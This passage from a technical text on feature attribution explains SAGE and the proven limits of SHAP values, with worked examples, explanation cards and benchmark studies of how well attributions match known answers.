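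$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\bar f,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr]$$

Here Y is the true outcome, ℓ is a loss such as squared error, f̄ is the model's average prediction, and f_S is the model's expected output given the features in S. The Shapley formula divides the total reduction in loss among the features. Each feature's share equals the average of its SHAP values across rows, computed for each row's loss instead of its prediction.

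Suppose the true outcome is x2, but an overfitted model predicts x2 + n, where n is a column unrelated to the outcome. If the two columns are independent and standard normal, each has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.80, so a bar plot ranks them equally.

Always predicting the average gives an expected loss of 1. Knowing only x2 reduces the loss to 0, and knowing only n raises it to 2. With both known, the loss is 1 again. x2 therefore has a SAGE value of +1 and n has a value of −1. They add up to 0 because this model is no more accurate than a constant prediction.

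For a model that makes the best possible predictions, SAGE values can't be negative under squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For such a model, if the features are independent and don't interact, each feature's SAGE value under squared error is the square of its root mean square SHAP. The SAGE value would be 0.99 for the rare feature described earlier and 0.04 for the common one.

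Covert and colleagues checked whether SAGE values predict accuracy. They generated several thousand subsets of features for each dataset, retrained a model on each subset, and compared its performance with the total importance of its features. The correlation was 0.98 for bike rentals with XGBoost, and 0.99 for bank marketing and 0.96 for credit quality, both with CatBoost.

Permutation tests, which shuffle one column at a time, did almost as well as SAGE on these three datasets and slightly better on credit quality. Retraining without one feature at a time did much worse on credit quality, with a correlation of 0.26. The comparison didn't include mean absolute SHAP, so it gives no direct evidence of how much better SAGE would be.

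Because SAGE uses outcomes, it can also help find corrupted data. Covert and colleagues changed how one column of the bank-marketing test data was recorded, for instance by converting call durations from minutes to seconds. Accuracy fell, and that column's SAGE value changed noticeably. SAGE needs labelled data, which a lender may not have until years after granting a loan. Computing SAGE values directly took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than averaging row-by-row SHAP values of the loss.

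Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use signed SHAP values to measure accuracy in another way, by explaining the predicted probability of each row's true class and averaging each feature's values over all rows. A feature's average need not be zero, because the explained output depends on the row's label, so swapping two rows no longer just reverses the sign. Across features, the averages add up to the accuracy of picking classes at random according to the model's probabilities, minus the accuracy of doing the same with the probabilities for an unrelated row.

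As defined, SAGE handles absent features the way conditional SHAP does, so it has the same problem with correlated features. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that SAGE can assign importance to features the model doesn't use, and that it gives most features a nonzero score. Covert and colleagues acknowledge the first property and consider it desirable in some cases. Their algorithm uses the marginal version instead, which can evaluate the model on impossible combinations of feature values.

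A high SAGE value also doesn't guarantee that a feature belongs in a smaller model. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples showing that satisfying the Shapley axioms isn't enough to make a score suitable for choosing features. For instance, SAGE's definition gives two duplicate columns equal credit, although a new model would need only one of them.

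## What has been proved about the limits of attributions

The examples so far show that SHAP values can mislead for particular models. Several research groups have proved more general results, each for a stated class of models and a stated use of the values.

### Predicting the effect of a small change

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that using the sign of a feature's SHAP value to infer how changing that feature would change the model's output can be no better than guessing. For example, a loan applicant may not be able to tell from a positive SHAP value for income whether a higher income would raise the score further.

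The theorem applies to attribution methods that are linear and complete (meaning their values satisfy efficiency), including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It also assumes a class of possible models rich enough that a function's shape near the explained row doesn't limit its shape elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

The idea of the proof needs only one feature. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 (in thousands) and the applicant earns 50. If income doesn't interact with other features, its SHAP value is the model's income term at 50 minus the average income term. Here are four possible income terms:

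| Model | Income term from 40 to 60 | Income term elsewhere | Average | SHAP value at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises from 0 to 2 | −0.25 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | Falls from 2 to 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | Rises from 0 to 2 | 2.25 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | Falls from 2 to 0 | 2.25 | 2 | −1 |

Models 1 and 2 give the applicant the same SHAP value, but a small raise increases model 1's output and decreases model 2's. The SHAP value compares the output at an income of 50 with an average that depends mostly on incomes far from 50. Changing the output at those distant incomes changes the SHAP value but not the slope at 50, so any local slope can occur with any SHAP value.

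Any rule that uses SHAP values to decide whether a small raise would increase the output must give the same answer for models 1 and 2, so it is wrong about one of them. More generally, in the worst case over the model class, the rule's accuracy when the true answer is yes and its accuracy when the true answer is no add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The same reasoning applies to advice to applicants about what to change, and to checks for whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore.

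The theorem requires piecewise-linear functions, such as those computed by many neural networks, so it doesn't directly cover tree ensembles. A tree's output is flat between split points, so a small enough change usually has no effect. But replacing the slopes in the table with staircases makes the example work for any increase large enough to cross a step.

How much this matters depends on what else is known about the model. In a linear model, the SHAP value and the feature's distance from its average together determine the slope exactly. The theorem doesn't show that a particular trained model behaves like models 1 to 4, although Bilodeau and colleagues report that their result applies to neural networks trained on real data.

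They propose asking a concrete question and running the model again to answer it. For example, evaluating the model at an income of 51 shows whether it is model 1 or model 2. They prove that repeated evaluation can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients on such questions.

### When an explanation narrows down the model

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether a user learns anything substantial about a model from one explanation, beyond the prediction itself. Their answer depends on which functions the user already considers possible, such as all decision trees of depth 3 or less. The prediction for a row x₀ rules out every function with a different output there, and the SHAP values then rule out every remaining function with different SHAP values at x₀.

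An explanation counts as informative if this last step leaves a less complex set of functions. The measure is Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a set of functions 𝓕 can fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)$$

Here x₁ to xₙ are random rows, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the remaining functions fit random labels as well as before, the explanation has not narrowed down the model's behaviour on other rows in this sense, even if it has ruled out a few functions. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but rules out no functions.

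Assuming continuous features, Günther and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP values are not informative for any tree or row when tree depth is unlimited. SHAP values at the explained row x₀ depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x₀. Random rows almost never share an exact value with x₀. A deep tree can therefore have a separate tiny leaf, with any label, around each random row, while its outputs elsewhere produce the required SHAP values.

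The same holds for a sum of deep trees that each use a single feature, even though such a model has no interactions and its SHAP values recover each feature's term exactly, apart from a constant. If age 43 contributes −0.22, age 44 could still contribute any amount, because a deep tree can jump between the two ages.

For trees with a known maximum depth K, SHAP values become informative once the number of random rows n is large enough. SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the tree's average output (the efficiency property), so the values and the prediction together determine that average. Fitting 2^K suitably placed rows uses all of the tree's leaves, which leaves little freedom to match a given average as well.

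Boosted ensembles fall between these two cases. An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree of depth at most 600, so the result for limited depth formally covers it. But the proof would then need at least 2^600 rows, so the result offers no assurance in practice.

Dependence between features can also make SHAP values uninformative. If two features are always equal and the user already knows the average output, marginal SHAP values carry no information in this sense, even for step functions on a known grid. The model's outputs where the two features differ affect the SHAP values but never a real prediction, so they can be set to produce any required SHAP values without changing real predictions.

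Even with deep trees, the user learns the model's exact average output. The definition is too strict to count this as informative, because the average doesn't determine the outputs on individual rows. The class of all deep trees also includes functions that no ordinary training run would produce. Someone who knows how a model was trained could start from a smaller class, where an explanation might be informative, but the theorems for deep trees don't cover that case.

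The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) replies more pragmatically that explanations might still be worth having if they lead people to better decisions, even if they reveal little about the model. That would have to be tested on people. The post also warns that proving SHAP right for models without interactions is far from solving explainability.

### Explanation cards

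Günther and colleagues suggest making explanations informative by either limiting the model's complexity or describing a whole region around the explained row. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) develops the second idea. An explanation card supplements the usual output with information about its stability and written guidance on how to read it. The model's provider, who can run extra checks, becomes responsible for stating which conclusions are justified.

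Their SHAP example concerns a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease from a public dataset of patients at several hospitals. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. On a dependence plot, other patients of about 43 have values between roughly −0.3 and −0.1, and a 53-year-old has a value of about zero. The doctor might draw three conclusions:

- Similar patients of a similar age have similar SHAP values for age.
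- This patient would have a higher predicted risk at 53.
- Predicted risk generally rises with age.

The SHAP values of similar patients don't necessarily show how changing a feature would change one patient's prediction. In a random forest with 100 trees of unlimited depth, one patient's nearest neighbours included people of almost the same age whose SHAP values had opposite signs. In a boosted model with 100 trees of depth 3, the SHAP values for age rose with age among one patient's neighbours, but increasing only that patient's age lowered the predicted risk.

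The function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ from the previous section shows how this can happen. When x₂ = −0.7, raising x₁ by 1 raises its own SHAP value by 0.3 but lowers x₂'s by 0.7, so the prediction falls by 0.4. A dependence plot for x₁ shows only the 0.3 increase. In the heart model, the SHAP values for exercise-induced angina (chest pain during exercise) varied among patients who all had it, so they depended on other features, possibly including age.

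#### What the card adds

The card defines a local region as a box around the feature values of the 50 patients most similar to the one being explained. On the example card, the box covers men aged 29 to 62 with resting blood pressure from 112 to 160 and cholesterol from 157 to 325, and it also limits several other measurements. The patient's score is 0.565, and the model classifies patients with positive scores as sick.

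For each feature, the card then plots three things:

- The SHAP values of the patient and the 50 neighbours.
- A fitted curve through those values, as an estimate of the feature's effect on the prediction.
- Two dotted lines showing how far the real effect can depart from that curve.

To draw the dotted lines for age, the researchers take each patient in the region and vary only the age, recording how the prediction changes. They shift each resulting curve so that it passes through that patient's SHAP value:

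$$c_i(t)=f(t,\text{other features of patient } i)-f(x_i)+\phi_{\text{age}}(x_i)$$

The dotted lines mark the highest and lowest values of these curves at each age t. The plot gives a fair picture of how age affects predictions in the region only if the lines are close together. The lines for age are close together on the example card, but on a second card, for a patient in the random forest, they are so far apart that the doctor should not use the plot to judge the effect of age.

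These curves come from rerunning the model with one feature changed, which is the remedy Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The doctor can use them to answer the question about age directly. The SHAP values mainly determine where the curves appear on the plot.

#### The guarantees behind the card

The first guarantee concerns stability. Suppose a card states that, throughout a region U, feature j's SHAP value stays within εⱼ of its value at x₀. Günther and colleagues prove that this makes the explanation informative for all trees or all continuous functions with outputs between 0 and 1, provided that U has positive probability and

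$$\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_d<\max\{f(x_0),\,1-f(x_0)\}.$$

The proof uses efficiency. If no SHAP value changes by more than its tolerance, the prediction can't change by more than the sum of the tolerances, so the remaining functions can no longer fit every set of random labels inside U.

This standard is easy to meet. If the prediction is 0.7 and the tolerances add up to 0.69, the explanation counts as informative, even though the user learns only that predictions in the region are at least 0.01. The proof also requires only the limit on how far the prediction varies, so a card that gave this limit without any SHAP values would count as informative too.

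A second theorem addresses the doctor's other two conclusions, which hold when the model has no interactions. Within the region, a feature's SHAP value can vary among patients with the same value of the feature. If this variance averages at most ε for every feature, a model without interactions can approximate the real one with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features and a standard deviation of 0.01 in each SHAP value among such patients, the root mean squared error is at most 0.1.

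The stability theorem requires the tolerances to hold everywhere in the region, but the card checks them only for the 50 neighbours. The card's dotted lines also show the limits for only those 50 patients, so another patient inside the same box could fall outside them. The researchers haven't yet tested whether doctors interpret predictions more accurately with a card, and they acknowledge that SHAP cards are more technical than their cards for loan applicants.

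They suggest cards could help providers comply with Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. This requirement applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

### A feature with zero SHAP values on every real row

Researchers often use mean absolute SHAP to decide which features they can ignore. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that dropping a feature can be unsafe even when its mean absolute SHAP is zero and its SHAP value is therefore zero on every row.

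The main example is a table with two features whose rows all lie on a ring in the plane. The model's output varies with feature 1, but feature 1's marginal SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring. Marginal SHAP computes these values by combining features from different rows, which produces points in the ring's hole and outside the ring. No real row lies at those points, so the model can output anything there, including values that exactly cancel feature 1's effect.

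The researchers found suitable outputs with a linear program, which works because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. They divided the plane into cells, required feature 1 to have a SHAP value of zero in every cell on the ring, and maximised the difference in output between two ring cells with the same value of feature 2.

A version with nine cells is small enough to check by hand. Each feature can be −1, 0 or 1, and only four combinations occur in the data, each in a quarter of the rows. The model is f = x₁(1 − 4x₂²). Its outputs on real rows are in bold.

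| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | −3 | **1** | −3 |
| x₁ = 0 | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| x₁ = −1 | 3 | **−1** | 3 |

The output equals x₁ on every real row, and the base value is 0. For the row (1,0), the prediction is 1. Knowing only that x₁ = 1 gives an expected output of −1, because x₂ is −1 or 1 in half of the background rows and the model returns −3 when x₁ = 1 is combined with either value. Knowing only that x₂ = 0 gives an expected output of 0. Revealing x₁ therefore lowers the expected output by 1 if it comes first and raises it by 1 if it comes second. These changes average to 0, so x₁ has a SHAP value of 0 and x₂ gets the full difference of +1 between the prediction and the base value.

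The SHAP value of x₁ is also 0 in the other three rows, so a bar plot would show no contribution from x₁, even though it alone determines every real prediction. Conditional SHAP, which never uses the impossible combinations, would assign all of the attribution to x₁ in this example.

#### Looking beyond the real rows

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that also checking the impossible rows solves the problem. These rows belong to the extended support, which consists of every combination of feature values that occur individually in the data (all nine cells in the example). A feature's marginal SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the model doesn't depend on that feature anywhere in it.

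With two features, the proof takes only a few lines. Let r(x₁) be the expected output when only x₁ is known, c(x₂) the expected output when only x₂ is known, and m the base value. The SHAP value of x₁ is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[r(x_1)-m+f(x_1,x_2)-c(x_2)\bigr].$$

If this is zero for every combination, then f(x₁,x₂) = c(x₂) + m − r(x₁). Averaging both sides over x₂ gives r(x₁) on the left and a constant minus r(x₁) on the right, so r(x₁) must be constant and f cannot depend on x₁. If the SHAP values are zero only on real rows, the equation may fail for other combinations, so this averaging step is no longer valid.

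For more features, the researchers write the SHAP value as the average expected output over coalitions that include the feature minus the average over coalitions that don't. They then use the theory of Lie algebras, which describes operations whose order matters, to show that the first average can be inverted, and conclude from this that the model ignores the feature.

In practice, a feature's mean absolute SHAP value may be small but not exactly zero. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, a mean of at most ε over the extended data guarantees that some function that doesn't use the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar bound, with an added term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP even if it approximates the true SHAP values poorly.

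The bound is loose for tables with many features. Always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so with 30 features the bound is informative only if mean absolute SHAP is below about 0.0003.

#### Permuting the columns

To apply the result, one shuffles each column of the data independently, then computes SHAP values using the shuffled table as both the background data and the rows to explain. Shuffling keeps the values in each column but removes the dependence between columns, so the shuffled rows cover the extended support. In the nine-cell example, with a large shuffled table, the mean absolute SHAP of x₁ rises from 0 to about 0.5, and that of x₂ is also about 0.5.

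A low score on shuffled data supports dropping a feature, but a high score doesn't show that the feature is needed, because the score may come entirely from impossible rows. When the score is small but not zero, the guarantee bounds only the average error over shuffled rows. If the original features are strongly dependent, real rows may be a tiny fraction of the shuffled ones, and the error on them could be much larger than the average.

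Ordinary training is unlikely to produce outputs that cancel as exactly as those in the ring example, but someone who wanted to hide a model's use of a feature could produce them deliberately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work that used the same gap to make an unfair model appear fair. They also found that scientists mostly use mean absolute SHAP to study the top features and are cautious about discarding the rest. They say that better methods exist for removing features.

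### Features that guarantee a prediction

The ring example depends on impossible rows. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) criticise exact SHAP values even when features are independent and every combination can occur. They use a logical definition of importance, based on abductive explanations. A set of features is an abductive explanation if fixing them at their values in the row guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and no smaller subset of them does. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

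Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, restate the argument with a model that has two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is −0.5 if x₂ = 0 and 1.5 if x₂ = 1. The row to explain is (1,1), for which the model predicts 1.

Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees this prediction, while fixing x₂ at 1 does not, since the output could still be 1.5. The only abductive explanation is x₁ alone, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. The SHAP values point the other way:

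| Order of revealing | Expected output at each step | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0.75 → 1 → 1 | +0.25 | 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 0.75 → 1.25 → 1 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| SHAP value | | 0 | +0.25 |

The relevant feature gets zero and the irrelevant one gets all the credit. These values are exact, so more samples or a better algorithm would not change them. Létoffé and colleagues also give examples with continuous features and smoothly changing outputs, so the conflict doesn't depend on abrupt steps.

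A relevant feature gets exactly zero only if its positive and negative contributions cancel. Irrelevant features get nonzero values more easily. One of the classifiers in Huang and Marques-Silva returns x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. For the row (1,0,1), it returns x₂, which is 0, and x₃ is irrelevant. With equally likely feature values, x₃ still has a SHAP value of +0.125, because knowing x₃ = 1 raises the expected output when x₁ is unknown.

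#### Two meanings of importance

The main objection is that logical relevance, which concerns what guarantees the prediction, is a different notion of importance from a SHAP value, which measures how much a feature changes the expected output on average. In the two-feature example, learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expectation when the features are revealed in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so zero is the correct average. It would be wrong only if taken to mean that x₁ plays no part in the prediction.

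Huang and Marques-Silva recognise that earlier criticism of explanation tools is open to the objection that some tools aim to rank features, not to select a relevant set. They still consider a ranking misleading if it places irrelevant features above relevant ones. This is a fair warning against reading a SHAP value of zero as "the model didn't use this feature".

Relevance also has drawbacks. It does not account for probability, so one extremely rare combination of feature values can make a feature relevant. For numerical outputs, it also depends on how large a change counts as a different prediction. If the two-feature model's outputs count as the same when they differ by no more than 0.5, then fixing x₂ at 1 also guarantees the prediction, and x₂ becomes relevant.

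Létoffé and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function. A coalition's value is 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. With this value function, a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

Unlike SHAP values, the new scores can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, or by how much. Adding a feature to a coalition can never remove a guarantee, so no score is negative, and the scores always sum to 1. For complex models, the researchers' program, nuSHAP, checks the guarantee only against a sample of rows, so a combination of feature values outside the sample could break it.

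In their tests, nuSHAP and SHAP often ranked features very differently. The tests compared the two methods' top five features with a measure that gives most weight to the highest ranks and equals 1 for identical rankings. For boosted trees on three datasets, agreement averaged between 0.05 and 0.43, depending on the dataset and on whether SHAP values were ranked with or without their signs. For single decision trees on two simpler datasets, it averaged between 0.69 and 0.84.

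Létoffé and colleagues conclude that scientists should reassess the most significant findings based on SHAP. This makes sense for findings that rely on a SHAP value as evidence that a feature was necessary or sufficient for a prediction. Low agreement between SHAP and another score doesn't justify reassessment by itself, because scores that measure different things should often disagree.

### The same function, computed in different ways

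Another limit follows from the formula for marginal SHAP, which uses only the explained row, the background data and the model's outputs on combinations of the two. If two models return the same output for every input, they have the same marginal SHAP values, even if they compute that output differently.

The four-row function with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 4 is an example. One program could compute it as A + B + 2AB, adding a bonus when both features are 1. Another could count how many features are 1 and square the count, since (A + B)² gives the same four outputs. A third could look up the output in a stored table. All three give A and B a SHAP value of 1.25 each in the row (1,1), so no analysis of these values could reveal which program was used.

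Many researchers consider this property desirable. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* calls it "implementation invariance", an axiom that other researchers proposed for neural networks. If the aim is to divide credit for an output among the inputs, two networks that always give the same outputs for the same inputs should get the same attributions.

SHAP values are limited as a description of a model's reasoning. A large SHAP value for postcode doesn't show that a transformer infers an applicant's income from the postcode and then uses that estimate, because a network that had memorised an adjustment for each postcode could return identical outputs. Telling such networks apart requires tests on their internal workings.

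Conditional SHAP has the same limit, since it also uses only the model's outputs and the distribution of the data. Removing columns from a foundation model's context has this limit too, although it also uses the model's outputs for tables with fewer columns. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is an exception, as the earlier example of two trees showed, but the difference there came from an arbitrary choice of first split, so it is little evidence of how a model reasons either.

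Two models with different exact marginal SHAP values for the same row and background data must compute different functions, though they may agree on every real row.

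## Experiments in which the right answer is known

The proofs in the previous section describe what SHAP values can fail to show in the worst case. Experiments can test more ordinary cases, but only if the correct attributions are known. A real dataset records each person's features and outcome, but not how much of a prediction should be attributed to each feature.

When the right answer is unknown, explanations are often judged by whether they agree with other explanation methods or seem plausible to experts. Katakam (2026) calls both checks circular in *AGOP-IxG*. Two methods can agree because they share an error, and an expert in lending may know little about what a particular model does.

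Another substitute, called ROAR, takes the features that a method ranks highest, replaces their values with averages, retrains the model and records how fast accuracy falls. Katakam applied it to SHAP and four other methods on the Adult census data and a table of credit-card defaults. The areas under the accuracy curves were all close to 0.4 and differed by less than 0.01 within each dataset, so the test could hardly separate the methods. On the census data, removing the 5–10% of columns that SHAP ranked highest even raised accuracy from 81.5% to about 82%. The retrained networks could probably get the same information from correlated columns.

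Researchers therefore build test cases in which they know the right answer. They write the function that generates the data, damage an explanation on purpose, simulate a world with known causes, or change a model's internal parts and measure the effect.

### Synthetic functions

Katakam generated tables with 5,000 rows and 20 columns, of which only five or six affect the label. Each row has three scores, one per class. After adding some noise to the scores, Katakam labelled the row with the highest-scoring class. There were three tasks:

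- Linear: each score is a weighted sum of the same five columns.
- Sparse nonlinear: the scores contain curves and products, such as sin(x₀) + x₁² and x₂x₃ + x₄.
- Interaction: the scores consist mostly of products, such as x₀x₁ + x₂.

The true attribution of a column is the gradient of the class's score with respect to that column, multiplied by the difference between the row's value and the column's average. Katakam dropped the signs and scaled the results to add up to 1 in each row, so the benchmark doesn't test direction.

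A neural network was trained on each task, and its outputs were explained with five methods. The SHAP method was DeepExplainer, the shap library's approximation for neural networks, with 200 background rows. The benchmark had no tree ensembles or transformers, so it doesn't test TreeSHAP. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, multiplies the network's gradient by a matrix that summarises gradients across the training data. This strengthens directions in which the output often varies and removes the weakest ones. LIME fits a small linear model to the network's outputs near the explained row.

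| Task | Rank correlation with truth: SHAP | AGOP-IxG | LIME | Share of credit on irrelevant columns: SHAP | AGOP-IxG | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 16% | 7% | 17% |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 41% | 24% | 62% |
| Interaction | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 50% | 40% | 63% |

The correlations understate how well the explanations rank the relevant columns. In the linear task, 15 columns tie at zero in the true ranking, but an estimate will usually give each a slightly different small value, so even an explanation that ranked the five relevant columns perfectly would score about 0.76. This limit is probably lower in the other tasks, where each class's score uses only two to four columns.

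The chosen truth also differs from what SHAP is meant to compute. The two agree for a linear score, but not for a term such as x₁². At x₁ = 1, the chosen truth is the gradient times the distance from the average, which is 2. The exact SHAP value is 0, because x₁² equals 1 at that point and also averages 1 over a standardised column, so the experiment would penalise an exact SHAP calculation.

The credit on irrelevant columns is harder to interpret. The networks fitted their training labels perfectly, including the noise, so they may well have used irrelevant columns to memorise individual rows. If so, SHAP correctly gave those columns some credit, and AGOP-IxG's filter may have removed a real part of the networks' behaviour. Katakam excluded misclassified rows for a related reason, but a network can also use noise in rows it classifies correctly. Either way, a column can receive a visible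 share of SHAP credit even if it is unrelated to the outcome.

### Rebuilding predictions from an explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. The known answer is then the model's output on new rows, so they don't have to define a true attribution.

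Selbæk and Hammer compared SHAP with LIME, partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE). ALE divides a feature's range into narrow intervals, measures the average change in output across each interval using only the rows inside it, and adds up the changes. Partial dependence and ALE give one curve per feature. To get a curve from SHAP, they divided the dependence plot into 20 bins with equal numbers of rows, averaged the SHAP values in each bin and joined the averages with straight lines. They did the same for LIME.

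To predict a new row, they read each feature's curve at the row's value and added the results to a constant. The score is the R² between these sums and the model's predictions on held-out rows. They used 13 real datasets and four kinds of model: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines.

| Explanation | R² when the curves are simply added | R² after refitting the scale of each curve |
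|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets, but its average lead shrinks from 0.096 to 0.018 when a regression rescales each curve. Most of the lead therefore came from SHAP's curves being closer to the right size, rather than having a better shape.

On all five synthetic designs with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, by 0.005 on average. This is expected, because when features are independent, the partial dependence curves are the model's main effects, and their sum is the best approximation of the model that uses one curve per feature. Averaging SHAP values at each value of a feature gives the same curve, since the interaction shares cancel out, so binning the SHAP values can only add error.

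Correlation changes this. In the earlier function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where the features had a correlation of 0.3, the SHAP value of x₁ was x₁ + x₁x₂ − 0.3. If the features are also normally distributed, x₂ averages 0.3x₁ among rows with a given x₁. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is the straight line x₁, but the averaged SHAP curve is

$$x_1+0.3\,x_1^2-0.3 .$$

The extra curvature captures part of the interaction, since a high x₁ now tends to come with a high x₂. The sum of the two SHAP curves reproduces 52% of the variation in the output, compared with 37% for the sum of the partial dependence curves. However, the SHAP curve for x₁ is a less pure description of x₁, because some of its shape comes from x₂.

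Selbæk and Hammer tested whether binning alone could account for the results by applying it directly to the model's own predictions, without an explanation method. After refitting, these curves had an R² of 0.781, lower than those from SHAP, ALE and partial dependence. They also shuffled the heights of each SHAP curve, which kept the sizes of the effects but attached them to the wrong feature values. The R² fell to −0.416, worse than always predicting the average. They didn't test other bin counts, and the method can't give an explanation a higher score for showing interactions.

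#### Why the two TreeSHAP versions scored alike

Selbæk and Hammer compared interventional TreeSHAP with the path-dependent version, which they call conditional, on random forests and gradient boosting. The scores differed by only 0.0004 (p = 0.92). In examples from earlier sections, different versions of SHAP differ on which feature matters, and even on the sign of a value.

Both findings can be true because the test measures only the sum of the curves, which may hardly change when one version of SHAP moves credit from one correlated feature to another. In the earlier example of a duplicated column, the two curves add up to exactly the right prediction on every real row however the credit is split, so marginal and conditional SHAP would both have an R² of 1.

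Averaging within bins hides further differences. In the earlier two-tree example, path-dependent and marginal SHAP give different signs for x₂'s contribution to one prediction when the tree splits on x₁ first. Yet applying Selbæk and Hammer's method to all 2,500 training rows of that tree gives almost the same R², 0.048 for the path-dependent values and 0.045 for the marginal ones. Both are low because the function is almost entirely an interaction.

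The benchmark results therefore support using either version to draw average effect curves for tree ensembles, but not treating the two as interchangeable when explaining one applicant's prediction or ranking correlated features.

#### Testing the scores themselves

Selbæk and Hammer tested six of the many scores that researchers have proposed for the quality of an explanation. They added increasing amounts of noise to explanations or shuffled their curves, then counted how often the undamaged version got the better score. If a score were unrelated to quality, this would happen half of the time.

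The undamaged version scored better on their own R² in 97% of cases, and in 98% on faithfulness correlation, which checks whether replacing features with their averages changes the output as the explanation implies. Infidelity, a related score based on small random changes to the input, detected noise well, but the shuffled curves scored better on it about 65% of the time. On two scores that are better when an explanation concentrates on a few features, the undamaged version won only about a third of the time, because noise tends to inflate a few features at random. A bar plot with two long bars and many short ones is easy to read, but that isn't evidence that it is accurate.

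### Changing how a column is encoded

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how SHAP values are affected by the way a feature is recorded, such as age in years or in ten-year bands. They trained XGBoost on 2018 census data from Virginia to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with age grouped into different numbers of bins.

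With fewer bins, age received smaller SHAP values and ranked lower on average. For some people, its rank changed by up to 20 places. The table has only eight original features, so this ranking must count each one-hot column separately. Among people for whom age had been the most important feature, it often dropped three to five places. Recoding race had similar effects. Keeping one racial category separate and merging the others lowered the average SHAP value of race, whichever category was kept.

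A model that receives age only as "under 50" or "50 and over" can't distinguish a 30-year-old from a 45-year-old, so it may really rely less on age. The SHAP explanation changed because the model changed, so these results don't mean that SHAP was wrong.

Hwang and colleagues also kept a trained model fixed and changed only the version of age that the explainer used. For one person, age fell from first to fifth place when age bands replaced exact ages. The two rankings explain predictions for different inputs, because banding changes the age the model receives. Suppose a linear model adds 0.05 to the log-odds per year of age and the average age is 42. A 30-year-old has a SHAP value of −0.6 for age. If a band replaces every age from 30 to 49 with 40, and the average stays at 42, the value becomes −0.1. The model's output rises by 0.5, and the new SHAP value is correct for a 40-year-old.

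Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, proves the general version for KernelSHAP. Explaining a fixed model with a binning step in front of it gives exactly the same SHAP values as explaining the model alone on a binned row with binned background data. This is because KernelSHAP only swaps values between rows, and binning a value before or after the swap gives the same result.

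Patel then measured the effect on a random forest trained on the Adult data. Patel grouped ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins, replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, and computed SHAP values for the same 120 people each time. Patel also repeated the calculations with the original ages and new random samples to measure KernelSHAP's sampling noise.

| Age encoding | Median change in age's SHAP value | Ratio to a repeat run's change | People whose predicted class changed |
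|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bins of equal width | 2.15 percentage points | 59 | 5.8% |
| 5 bins of equal width | 0.33 | 9 | 1.7% |
| 10 bins of equal width | 0.12 | 3.4 | 0.8% |

Bins with equal numbers of people gave changes between 0.09 and 0.62 points. All the changes exceeded the sampling noise, but the noise was tiny, so a large ratio of change to noise can still mean a small effect. The three wide bins also alter the data drastically, since they replace every age below about 41 with 29.

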